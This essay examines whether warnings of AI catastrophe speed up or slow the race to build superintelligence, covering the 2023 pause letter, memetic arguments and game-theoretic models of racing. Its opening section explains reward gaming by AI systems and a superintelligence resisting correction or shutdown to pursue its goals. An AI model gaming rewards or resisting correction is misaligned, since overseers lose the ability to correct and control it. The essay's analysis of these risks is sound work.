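# Whether public warnings of AI catastrophe speed up or slow down the race to build advanced AI

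## The two stories about advanced AI and what it would mean for one to affect the other

People who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or disempower humanity usually want companies to build it more slowly or not at all. Observers disagree about whether the warnings have that effect. Some critics, and some of the people who give the warnings, believe that they also draw attention to how powerful AI will be, which attracts founders, money and governments that speed up its development.

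The *catastrophe narrative* is the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Opponents often call it "doomerism". The *race narrative* is the claim that companies or countries are competing to build advanced AI first, and that coming second would be a serious loss. A narrative here means a claim that people repeat in public to explain events and urge a response, whether or not it is true.

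The catastrophe narrative mostly concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Many researchers expect it to follow soon after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people, because AGI could take over AI research and speed up the development of its successors. The danger comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains that developers reward a system for behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Developers also see what a system does but not why, so good behaviour in training may not continue in use. Almost any goal is also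 easier to reach with more power, more resources and no risk of being shut down. A superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals would therefore have reason to resist correction, even without malice towards people, and its makers would be too far outmatched to switch it off.

Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, distinguishes two contests in the race narrative, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates the American fear of losing to China to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. By 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China was recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump's version of the narrative, which Rendall and colleagues quote, is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

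People who describe AI development as a race disagree about what the loser would lose. In the strong form of the story, the first country to automate AI research gains a lead that compounds and uses it to build weapons and defences that nobody can match. This gives it a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could disarm every opponent with little loss to itself. In the weak form, the winner gains commercially and diplomatically. David Sacks, while White House AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI. Only the strong form has much in common with the catastrophe narrative.

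### Where the two stories agree and where they part

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted the published views of experts and found that people who expect the first builder to dominate the world largely agree with people who expect extinction about how fast AI will improve and how far it will go. Set side by side, with the race narrative in its strong form, the premises look like this:

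| Question | Catastrophe narrative | Race narrative |
|---|---|---|
| How powerful will AI become? | Powerful enough to take control away from people | Powerful enough to give its owner control over everyone else |
| How soon? | Perhaps within a few years | Perhaps within a few years |
| Will someone build it? | Probably, unless companies and governments act together | Yes, and a rival will if we do not |
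| Can its makers control it? | Not by any method they are on course to have in time | Yes, or well enough when the time comes |
| Will rivals agree to stop? | They can, since all of them would share the disaster | No, they would use the time to catch up |
| What should we do? | Slow down or stop | Get there first |

The two camps disagree less about control than they appear to. Hardly anyone who expects superintelligence soon thinks people could control a system with the wrong goals. Amadori and colleagues report that both camps, and many company heads, accept this. The optimists think researchers will solve the alignment problem before anyone builds such a system. The physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell had already identified the point of dispute in 2014, when they wrote that the short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it" and the long-term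 impact on "whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, 2025).

Whether rivals would stop is a separate question from whether AI can be controlled, and a person can be pessimistic about both. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that train the most capable models, have both signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI* that both men also say a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do. These positions are consistent, because if AI is dangerous and somebody reckless is going to build it anyway, a company or country that thinks itself careful has an argument for going first. So a listener who accepts the whole warning about control may still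 race, depending on what they believe others will do.

That belief is open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues find little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and Transformer reports that AI+, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI. Many people also reject the premises that the two stories share. They expect AI to take over a great deal of human work, for better or worse, but not to give one country control of the world or cause human extinction. Amadori and colleagues call this view the "replacement doctrine."

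### The two statements of 2023

The catastrophe narrative had circulated among specialists for decades. Two short documents made it widely known in the spring of 2023.

The first was an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published on 22 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check them. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not asking anyone to halt all AI research or to withdraw products already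 on sale. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the early signatories, and the institute's count stands at 31,810 signatures.

The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. It also described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". The idea of a race was therefore part of the warning from the start, though the letter used it as a reason to stop.

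On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a much shorter text, the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show experts who took the risk seriously how many others did. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it. So did Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, Bill Gates, and several scientists at Chinese institutions, including Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction* noted that none from Meta did.

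Complying with the letter would have required a laboratory to give up half a year of training and trust its competitors to do the same, whereas the head of a company could sign the statement without changing the next training run. In Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, called for global action on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war, but the sentence that people signed proposes no measures. The letter is therefore easier to judge by its results. The statement was meant to influence what people believe and feel able to say, so any effect it had on the pace of AI would have come through other people's decisions.

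### What counts as helping or hindering

A warning helps the race if it causes AI capabilities to improve faster, more money and people to go into building them, more competitors to enter, or developers to take less care. It hinders the race if it pushes any of these the other way. A single warning can easily move these four measures in different directions, so they need to be kept separate.

Most people who talk of speeding up or slowing down mean the *pace of capability gains*. The research group METR, for example, measures this by the length of the tasks that an AI system can finish on its own.

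*Money and people* are inputs. They are easier to count than capabilities and tend to change first, so they may show a warning's effect before any model does. But they are less conclusive, because a larger budget can go into safety research or be wasted.

The *number of competitors* also matters. A survey that Rendall and colleagues cite found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries in 2020. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, each new entrant adds to the danger even if the leaders don't speed up.

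*Care* covers the testing, safety research and outside rules that stand between a new capability and its release. The race narrative can be used to justify less of it. The US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered AI into a range of military systems, arguing that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote this remark with some alarm in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) expresses the attitude as a slogan, "win first, tidy up later".

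Suppose a warning persuades some cautious engineers to found their own company. Care may well increase, at least at that company, but so do the number of competitors, the money and talent in the field, and perhaps the pace. Or suppose the leading company becomes alarmed and slows down alone. Progress at the front slows and its rivals catch up, which leaves more companies in close competition. How much the rivals would gain is uncertain. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI knowledge leaks so readily that a fast leader speeds up its rivals. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems in extended reasoning, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If they are right, a slower leader would also slow its rivals to some extent.

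Nobody has a formula for combining the four measures, so claims that warnings "backfired" or "worked" mean little unless they specify which measure changed. Someone who fears loss of control, for example, cares most about whether safety work keeps up with capabilities. For that person, a warning that brought more money into both might be good or terrible, depending on how much went to each.

### The missing comparison

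Money has poured into AI since 2023, and more companies now openly aim at superintelligence. We can infer almost nothing from this about the effect of the warnings, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before the pause letter, and a product like that would have attracted investors even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The laboratories went on training larger models after the letter, but that also doesn't show that the letter had no effect, since they might have gone faster, or tested less, without it.

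The effect of a warning is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second history, called the counterfactual, but writers on the subject often make claims about it. Arbel and Tokson, for instance, say that without the belief in a race, laboratories would balance safety and profit more carefully, although ordinary competition would continue. This is plausible, and it is a useful reminder that the commercial motive would remain even without the race story. But it is a judgement about an imagined world, and they offer no measurement to support it.

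The effect also depends on which warnings one imagines removing. If the Future of Life Institute had not published its open letter in March 2023, some other group would probably have published something similar within months, so the effect of that one letter may be small even if the combined effect of all such warnings is large. Removing all of them means going back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion", and no one can know how history would have gone from there. The warnings did not create the race on their own, because the race narrative does not depend on talk of extinction. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that limits on American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave the country behind its Chinese competitors.

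Some evidence bears more directly than timing on what would have happened without the warnings. People who founded a company or drafted a law sometimes explain their motives, though they have reasons to flatter themselves and may misremember. Experimenters can show a warning to half of a random sample and compare the two halves. This measures the warning's effect on opinions, which are several steps removed from any training run.

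The public argument tends to mix three questions: whether the people who warn are sincere, whether they are right, and what their warnings do. This section concerns the third and does not try to settle the second. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a claim about effects, which could hold even if every warner were honest and correct. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders believe what they say but denies that this is a reason to believe them. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the insiders' motives by pointing out that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. The survey is good evidence against a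 corporate plot and some evidence that the danger is real, but it is not evidence about whether warnings speed up or slow down AI development.

Experts remain divided on whether the danger is real. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support and almost no attention to the chips, money and politics on which any such future depends. Rendall and colleagues think the possibility is serious enough that ignoring it would be foolish. A warning can speed up or slow down the development of advanced AI whether or not it is true. But its truth matters when judging whether that effect was welcome, because delay is a great benefit if the danger is real and does considerable harm if it is not.

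A warning can affect the pace of AI development in several ways. It spreads ideas, and some writers argue that the catastrophe and race narratives reinforce each other as they spread. It may change the incentives of rival companies or countries. It may lead people to found, join or leave AI companies. Investors and journalists can treat it as an advertisement, and governments can conclude from it that AI is a weapon and start programmes of their own. It can also frighten the public into demanding limits, and so lead to the slowdown that the people who issued it wanted. By September 2026, companies and governments were openly debating a slowdown, and *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were raising the alarm themselves.

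## How warnings and the race spread each other's ideas

Some of the people who worry most about AI catastrophe also worry about which ideas their own warnings spread. In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the Czech AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit wrote in an advice post, *Talking publicly about AI risk*, that the "doom memeplex" has, "to some extent, a symbiotic relationship" with the memeplex of the race toward AGI. A meme is an idea that people copy from one another, and a *memeplex* is a group of memes that spread together because each makes the others easier to believe or repeat. Kulveit was claiming that the catastrophe narrative and the race narrative help each other gain believers, even though they recommend opposite things.

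Later that month, *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* (2023) extended Kulveit's line into a stronger claim, that talk of doom speeds up AI capabilities and capabilities spread the talk of doom. Kulveit's claim is about what people believe and discuss, while the stronger one is about how fast companies build. Most of the problems with the memetic account come from confusing these two claims.

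Writers on memes often speak of what an idea "wants" as shorthand for selection. People repeat some versions of an idea more than others, and after a while those are the versions most people have heard. Kulveit feared, for instance, that people gripped by the catastrophe narrative would reward one another for high estimates of the danger and be slow to notice if somebody solved the alignment problem.

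### Each story as an argument for the other

When a reader asked Kulveit to explain the symbiosis, he began with how the race helps the warnings spread. Visible progress makes catastrophe easier to imagine, and he thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 had probably done more to spread worry about AI than all the earlier outreach by safety researchers combined.

Warnings also encourage the race, because the two stories share the premises that AI will be extraordinarily powerful and that somebody will probably build it. Kulveit observed that a certain type of person who accepts both premises wants to join the race and lead it. His example was Elon Musk, whose fears about AI contributed to the founding of OpenAI.

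He also argued that the two camps picture the future in the same way, and that this picture can guide what people build. Both imagine a single project building a single system that pulls far ahead of everything else. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo has made a similar complaint about *AI 2040*, a recent scenario and policy plan from AI safety writers. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his objection that they take an eventual race between the United States and China as given and look for ways to make AI safer within it, which makes racing "seem like the default option, and not racing seem naive". It replies that history makes racing look like the default. The United States and the Soviet Union went through the Cuban missile crisis before they signed the test-ban treaty of 1963.

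People who think superintelligence is a fantasy have noticed the same overlap, though they agree with Kulveit about almost nothing else. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticizes talk of AGI for adding a "veneer of inevitability", the idea that if one company doesn't build it, another will. Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, quote a book by two of them that calls "doomers" and "boosters" two sides of the same coin, because both believe that autonomous, powerful AI is coming.

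Warnings and the race clearly share ideas, but it is less clear that the warnings show developers how to build advanced AI. Nobody can train a model from a description of how it might take over the world. A warning can still supply a goal, though, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described this kind of danger. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an *attention hazard* as a risk that comes merely from drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Bostrom had in mind an enemy who must search countless possible ways to do harm for the best one. If defenders talk mostly about viruses, the enemy learns that viruses are promising, and each further discussion makes the idea more salient.

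The comparison is imperfect because an AI founder isn't looking for a way to do harm. But the founder faces a similar search among all the things a clever person could work on, and a warning about superintelligence identifies one of them as the most consequential. This hazard runs one way, from the warning to the builder, so it doesn't require a loop between two memeplexes. It should also shrink as the subject becomes familiar. A warning in 2011 could have introduced an ambitious programmer to the idea of AGI, but a programmer today has probably come across it many times. Bostrom conceded that efforts to think about existential risk might do more harm than good, and said only that "one likes to believe" otherwise.

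### Opponents who carry each other's message

The Toxoplasma post takes its title and model from Alexander's *The Toxoplasma Of Rage* (2014), an essay about why activists so often publicise the cases that do their cause most harm. Its opening example is the animal-rights group PETA. Most people who learn about factory farming dislike it, so campaigners against it lack attention rather than agreement. Vegan Outreach, a careful and responsible charity, gets hardly any attention, while PETA gets plenty by offending people, some of whom then vow to eat more meat out of spite. Alexander's "PETA Principle" is that the more controversial something is, the more people talk about it. On his own blog, posts about charity drew about 2,000 views, and posts that set readers against one another drew about 16,000.

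Toxoplasma is a parasite that passes from cats to rats and gets back into cats by changing the rats' behaviour so that cats catch them. Alexander thought some political conflicts have a similar cycle. American bombing radicalises young men in Afghanistan, and the attacks that follow enrage Americans, which leads to more bombing. Jihad and the war on terror each bring the other recruits in this way, even though they are enemies.

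The Toxoplasma post offers seven pieces of evidence that warnings and AI capabilities are related in this way:

| Evidence | Direction of influence | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman's remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading voice of the catastrophe narrative, did more than anyone else to accelerate AGI | Warning to building | One person's opinion |
| Engineers who hear the warning might find the work enticing, or see a race, or think AGI inevitable, and join in | Warning to building | A possibility, without cases |
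| Funders and executives who hear it might see a huge opportunity | Warning to building | A possibility, without cases |
| New capabilities make the warning more relevant | Building to warning | A plausible generalisation |
| People who expect doom follow and discuss each advance | Warning to publicity for AI | An observation about one community |
| The two gain and lose status together: Yudkowsky wrote for years, but his *Time* article and TED talk came only after major advances | Both ways, though the example runs from building to warning | A correlation |
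| Ideas benefit from conflict, and these two make good adversaries | Both ways | An analogy with Alexander's cases |

The evidence that progress in AI spreads the warning is fairly good. The post supports the claim that the warning speeds up progress with only Altman's opinion and two guesses about how people might react. Its opening note expresses confidence in the individual facts but not in the framework as a whole.

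Alexander cited survey figures showing that the share of white Americans who thought the police were racially unbiased rose from 35% to 52% after the 2014 protests over a police shooting in Ferguson, Missouri. He read this as a backlash against the campaign, but allowed that the wording of the question might explain it. The Toxoplasma post has no comparable figure for AI.

The analogy also fails at an important point. Alexander's opponents recruit for each other by giving offence, but an engineer who reads a warning and then joins an AI company has usually not taken offence. The engineer has believed the claim that AI could be very powerful and not the claim that it could be catastrophic. One reader of the post joked that somebody who hears a machine could be strong enough to kill us all will reason that it must also be strong enough to make us billionaires. Some enthusiasts for AI do seem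 to define themselves against the people who warn. Beff Jezos, a leading voice of the "effective accelerationist" movement, says one of its goals is to help a natural process speed up "rather than attempt to decelerate it". But training a frontier model is far more expensive than expressing spite.

Warnings can draw people into building advanced AI by antagonizing them or by convincing them that AI will be powerful. A calmer tone would reduce the first effect but hardly change the second, because the claim that AI will be powerful is part of the warning.

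### People who hold both beliefs

The jihadist and the American hawk are different people, but in AI the same person often believes both stories. Karpf, for example, describes sincere insiders who work in the laboratories they warn about. The account so far explains why such a person might have joined a laboratory, but not how they stay.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit starts from a theory that treats the brain as a prediction machine, which tries to reduce the mismatch between what it expects and what it observes. Beliefs can also conflict with one another, and people feel this conflict as discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. Someone who builds AI, knows the argument that it could be disastrous, and thinks of themselves as a good person will find relief in any idea that reconciles these facts. They are likely to keep that idea and pass it on,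 whether or not it is true. When thousands of people feel the same discomfort, somebody will sooner or later put together an idea that eases it, usually from older ideas.

Besides guilt about building AI, Kulveit also attributes the discomfort to sadness at becoming obsolete, dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side of history, and the habit of equating technology with progress, a habit that has served people well for centuries. *Successionism*, the view that AI's replacement of humanity would be desirable, heroic or inevitable, relieves the discomfort from all of these at once. The computer scientist Richard Sutton, for example, compares AI systems to children, whom we guide until they grow into beings of their own.

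Successionists are rare, and the more common justifications that Kulveit mentions in passing matter more to the pace of AI: that it is better if "the good guys" develop AGI, that safety work has to happen close to the frontier, or that the risk isn't so high. A person who believes either of the first two can accept the entire warning and keep building. The first is also the basic argument of the race narrative, so anyone who uses it to ease their conscience spreads that narrative too. On Kulveit's account, the reasoning would spread even if it were unsound.

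He adds that the pressure grows as AGI approaches and is strongest among people socially close to the companies. Comparing lab staff with equally well-informed outsiders could test this, but he reports no such comparison. One reader who defended succession replied that they didn't work in AI and so had none of the temptations he described.

Ngo raised a more serious objection, that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. Other readers gave examples. One wondered whether a very high estimate of doom might be comforting, since further bad news then hurts less and nobody in particular is to blame for failure. Another recalled the economist Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling they know a hugely important secret. A theory that explains alarm and complacency equally well can't predict which one will spread. Kulveit granted that he has similar worries about the doom memeplex.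 He defended his choice of target by arguing that successionism helps nobody predict or do anything and that almost no philosophers endorse it, so its spread needs some other explanation. But that argument requires him to judge the belief on its merits first, which the talk of memes was supposed to avoid.

Destructive ideas may die out, but only after they have done their harm. Kulveit discusses an example in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a young woman among the Xhosa of southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 animals, some 40,000 people starved, and the belief died out in the disaster. If a race to superintelligence would end in catastrophe, the belief that one has to race could keep spreading until the catastrophe happened.

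### Does shared attention speed anything up?

Even if both narratives gain followers together, that wouldn't show that warnings make companies build faster, because an impressive new product such as ChatGPT can attract both investment and attention to the warnings. The Toxoplasma post's example seems to fit this explanation, since Yudkowsky had been giving the same warning for years before the technology changed. Attention can also grow on both sides while the warning, on balance, slows the race, if most of the people it reaches come to oppose it.

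Several readers thought the post described the past. One wrote that even if Altman was right about Yudkowsky, people now pursue AGI for profit, power and status and don't need anyone to point it out to them. This fits the idea of an attention hazard and seems right about new warnings. But old warnings may still be contributing to the race, because if fear of AI helped to start a company ten years ago, that company is still competing today.

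Others argued that silence would achieve nothing, because market forces will produce AGI sooner or later and the only choice is whether anyone warns us first. One reader added that if nobody mentioned the danger, people would still build AGI, "maybe just a bit slower", and would walk into disaster unprepared. The same reader thought that dismissing AI as empty hype to deter investors was too transparent a lie to last. Another reason to doubt silence, from Bostrom, is that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A commenter on Ngo's retrospective *What just happened?* answered the talk of inevitability by saying that a slippery slope to hell is no reason to jump onto it. The arguments against silence are good reasons to keep warning people, but they are weaker as replies to the memetic account. Anyone who says development would be "a bit slower"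 without warnings accepts that warnings speed it up, and people who say AGI will come "sooner or later" don't address when, which is the point in dispute.

The strongest objection is that warnings also recruit opponents of the race. A reader of Kulveit's post expected warnings to bring far more people into safety work and the campaign for a slowdown than into the companies, and thought the resulting laws could delay AGI overall. This objection has some force because the safety field is much smaller than AI research as a whole. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written in about 2023, estimated that there were roughly 300 full-time technical safety researchers and perhaps 100,000 or more people in all of AI research. On those figures, a warning that sent 100 people into building AI and 30 into safety would enlarge the first field by 0.1% and the second by 10%.

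This estimate could be wrong for two reasons. One founder of a frontier company may matter more than thousands of ordinary researchers, and people who go into safety may end up helping to build advanced AI. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened?*, argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI capabilities over the past decade, and that this made the distinction between the two kinds of research mostly meaningless. If he is right, some of the 30 should be counted with the 100.

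The claim that warnings speed up building can be tested without a theory of memes. If it is right, then when a warning spreads for reasons unconnected with any new AI system, such as a bestselling book or a film, hiring, investment or the number of new projects should rise more than they otherwise would have. If they stayed level or fell, the claim would be wrong, even if both narratives kept gaining followers together. Warnings in a small language offer another comparison, because they seldom spread beyond its speakers. Kulveit gave his interviews in Czech for that reason. He reports that a fair number of the people he met admitted in private to being worried, and he mentions nobody who went on to build AGI.

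The most direct evidence would be histories of people who heard a warning and changed what they did. One sceptical reader of the Toxoplasma post looked for cases in which warnings of doom had advanced AI capabilities, found OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's newest AI venture, and asked whether there were any others on that scale.

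## When fear of AI gives a rival a reason to build it first

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when a warning slows a race and when it speeds it up. The numbers in the game below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Two developers each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains V and the loser loses K. A catastrophe costs each of them D, whoever caused it. Its probability is p₁ if one developer races and p₂ if both do, and two racers are equally likely to win. One developer's average payoff is then:

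| | Rival holds | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold** | 0 | −(1 − p₁)K − p₁D |
| **Race** | (1 − p₁)V − p₁D | (1 − p₂)(V − K)/2 − p₂D |

With D at 100, four sets of beliefs give these results:

| What the developers believe | If the rival holds | If the rival races | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: V = K = 10, p₁ = 5%, p₂ = 10% | Race 4.5, hold 0 | Race −10, hold −14.5 | Race |
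| Only the danger rises: p₁ = 15%, p₂ = 30% | Race −6.5, hold 0 | Race −30, hold −23.5 | Hold |
| The prize rises as well: V = K = 40 | Race 19, hold 0 | Race −30, hold −49 | Race |
| Each thinks itself safer: V = K = 10, with a danger of 15% if it builds alone, 40% if the rival does and 30% if both race | Race −6.5, hold 0 | Race −30, hold −46 | Do what the rival does |

At the starting point, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get −10, when both could have had 0 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a warning persuades both developers that the danger is three times as great and changes nothing else, each does better by holding back, and the race stops. People who issue warnings hope for this result.

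But a warning that describes AI powerful enough to take over the world may also persuade them that the winner would gain far more and the loser would suffer far more. If V and K rise to 40, racing is better again, and both developers race even though they believe the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A smaller increase would also be enough. At this higher level of danger, racing becomes the better choice once V and K pass about 17.6, so a warning that triples the perceived danger can fail to prevent a race if it also nearly doubles the perceived prize.

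A higher V gives a developer more reason to start racing while the rival holds back, whereas a higher K gives it more reason to follow a rival who has already started. Suppose the warning raised the danger and K but left V at 10. A developer would still hold if the rival held, but would race if the rival raced, because its payoff would be −40.5 from racing and −49 from holding. Warnings about how bad it would be to come second therefore can't end a mutual pause by themselves, but they make each side's restraint depend on trusting the other.

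### The belief that one is the safer builder

In the last row of the table, both developers accept that AI is dangerous, but each thinks it would be less dangerous in its own hands. Each would hold if the other held and race if the other raced. These two outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. Both prefer the outcome in which they both hold, but reaching it depends on each trusting the other to hold. This situation is called a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

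A developer can end up in this position without believing it is much safer than its rival. With these numbers, it does better by joining a race if it puts the danger from the rival building alone above about 22%. If it also puts the danger from its own project below about 9%, it does better by racing even when the rival holds back. The founders of some AI companies acted on this kind of belief.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, described the same reasoning in "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a 2023 essay for *Time*. She imagines a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore that everyone could reach by stepping carefully. One person thinks the ice may break under a sprinter, but also that Bob might sprint anyway, and reasons, "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob."

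When two developers each believe they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong. A warning that blames careless developers may encourage this mistake, because few people think of themselves as careless. The mistake is harder to make when the warning is that nobody knows how to control superintelligence.

### Does a greater danger deter?

Grace mainly argues that AI differs from a classic arms race, in which two countries keep buying weapons and neither gains an advantage, but either would lose by stopping alone. In that kind of race, one side could get ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case a party can lose by rushing. She lists what this depends on, including how much safety a slower pace buys, how far one party's precautions protect everyone, how bad it is to come second, and how much the danger rises when others speed up, but she doesn't estimate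 any of these. Her argument gives a good reason to doubt the comparison with an arms race, but it doesn't establish that holding back is better.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, argues that a mutual pause is stable once the chance that the winner loses control exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from catastrophe. The threshold is 10% for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

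The post replied to Hunter Ash, a writer who had argued that deterrence fails unless the risk is "well north of 50%". He reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, but building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, so the loser has no chance to retaliate. The formula gives 50% only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, which hardly anyone believes. Ash's worry about a secret project is harder to answer, because a pause that is stable between parties who trust each other may collapse if one suspects the other of cheating.

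*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline and an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A, the other receives B, and both lose c if either accelerates. If accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is less than a quarter of the gap between A and B. When c is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, but mutual acceleration remains stable too.

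They also considered a version in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and concluded that cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Their inequality supports this only when the prize outweighs the danger; when the danger is greater, an early arrival favours restraint. A warning that AGI is coming soon would therefore strengthen whichever motive was already stronger, to race or to hold back.

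In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) worked out how bad a catastrophe has to seem before states will pause. In their model, a winner who raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a winner who paused for safety has none. For two evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas imply that racing is the only stable outcome if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, racing and pausing are both stable. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does. If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it.

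They argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cite the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement, opinion polls, and the government safety institutes that followed. Two of the seven authors have posts at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter. They conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people assume, "keeping the other variables stable". But a warning may also change how much states think winning is worth, and the argument includes no evidence that the 2023 warnings did not. Abraham and colleagues list a link between the reward for winning and the cost of losing control among the possibilities that could change their own results.

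Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from deploying first. He assumes that the race has already started, that the winner takes almost everything, and that a catastrophe would hurt both players equally. Each player then faces the same catastrophe whether or not it deploys first, so the harm doesn't affect its decision. A larger catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. He thinks even a real but limited AI disaster would not stop the race.

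The two-player game shows how much Tan's result depends on assuming that a second racer adds no danger. Once the rival is racing, the catastrophe affects a developer's choice only through the danger that joining would add, (p₂ − p₁)D. If joining adds none, D drops out and the developer races to avoid losing, however terrible the catastrophe. If a close race makes people cut corners, D still affects the choice. Tan's result therefore applies best to people who think the disaster is equally likely with or without them, as some who have heard years of warnings may well do.

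He attributes his disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing, since they model a choice made before the race begins. His two remedies change payoffs the players don't share. One would make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for it, and the other would divide the prize so that coming second is less of a loss.

### Do the reasons for racing defeat themselves?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual premises for racing to build superintelligence but argue that they are reasons not to race. The premises are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

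If both are true, a race could start a war. A system that could disarm a nuclear power threatens that country's survival, so a rival who sees it coming has reason to attack the data centres before the system is finished. A state could escape this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to hide the project, but the demand for chips and electricity would probably give it away. Or the rivals might hold off attacking because they expected to win, but they would expect that only if the race were so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Spying doesn't help, because a rival that succeeds at it keeps up in the race and one that fails has more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues also expect a race to increase the chance that a crisis over Taiwan turns into war.

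If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, loss of control would also be more likely. Other states could keep up with gradual improvement, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enough power to overthrow their own government, so a democracy that raced to protect itself might fall even if it won.

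The argument about control is a good reply to the fear that warnings inflate the prize. In the two-player game, racing became attractive again when V and K rose to 40 and D stayed at 100. But if AI is worth four times as much because it is more powerful, losing control of it may also be four times as bad. With D at 400, holding is better whatever the rival does (0 against −26, and −94 against −120). The decision depends on the size of the prize relative to the catastrophe, so a message that enlarges both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. The reply is weaker for people who already expect extinction, because the catastrophe can't seem much worse to them but the prize can still seem larger.

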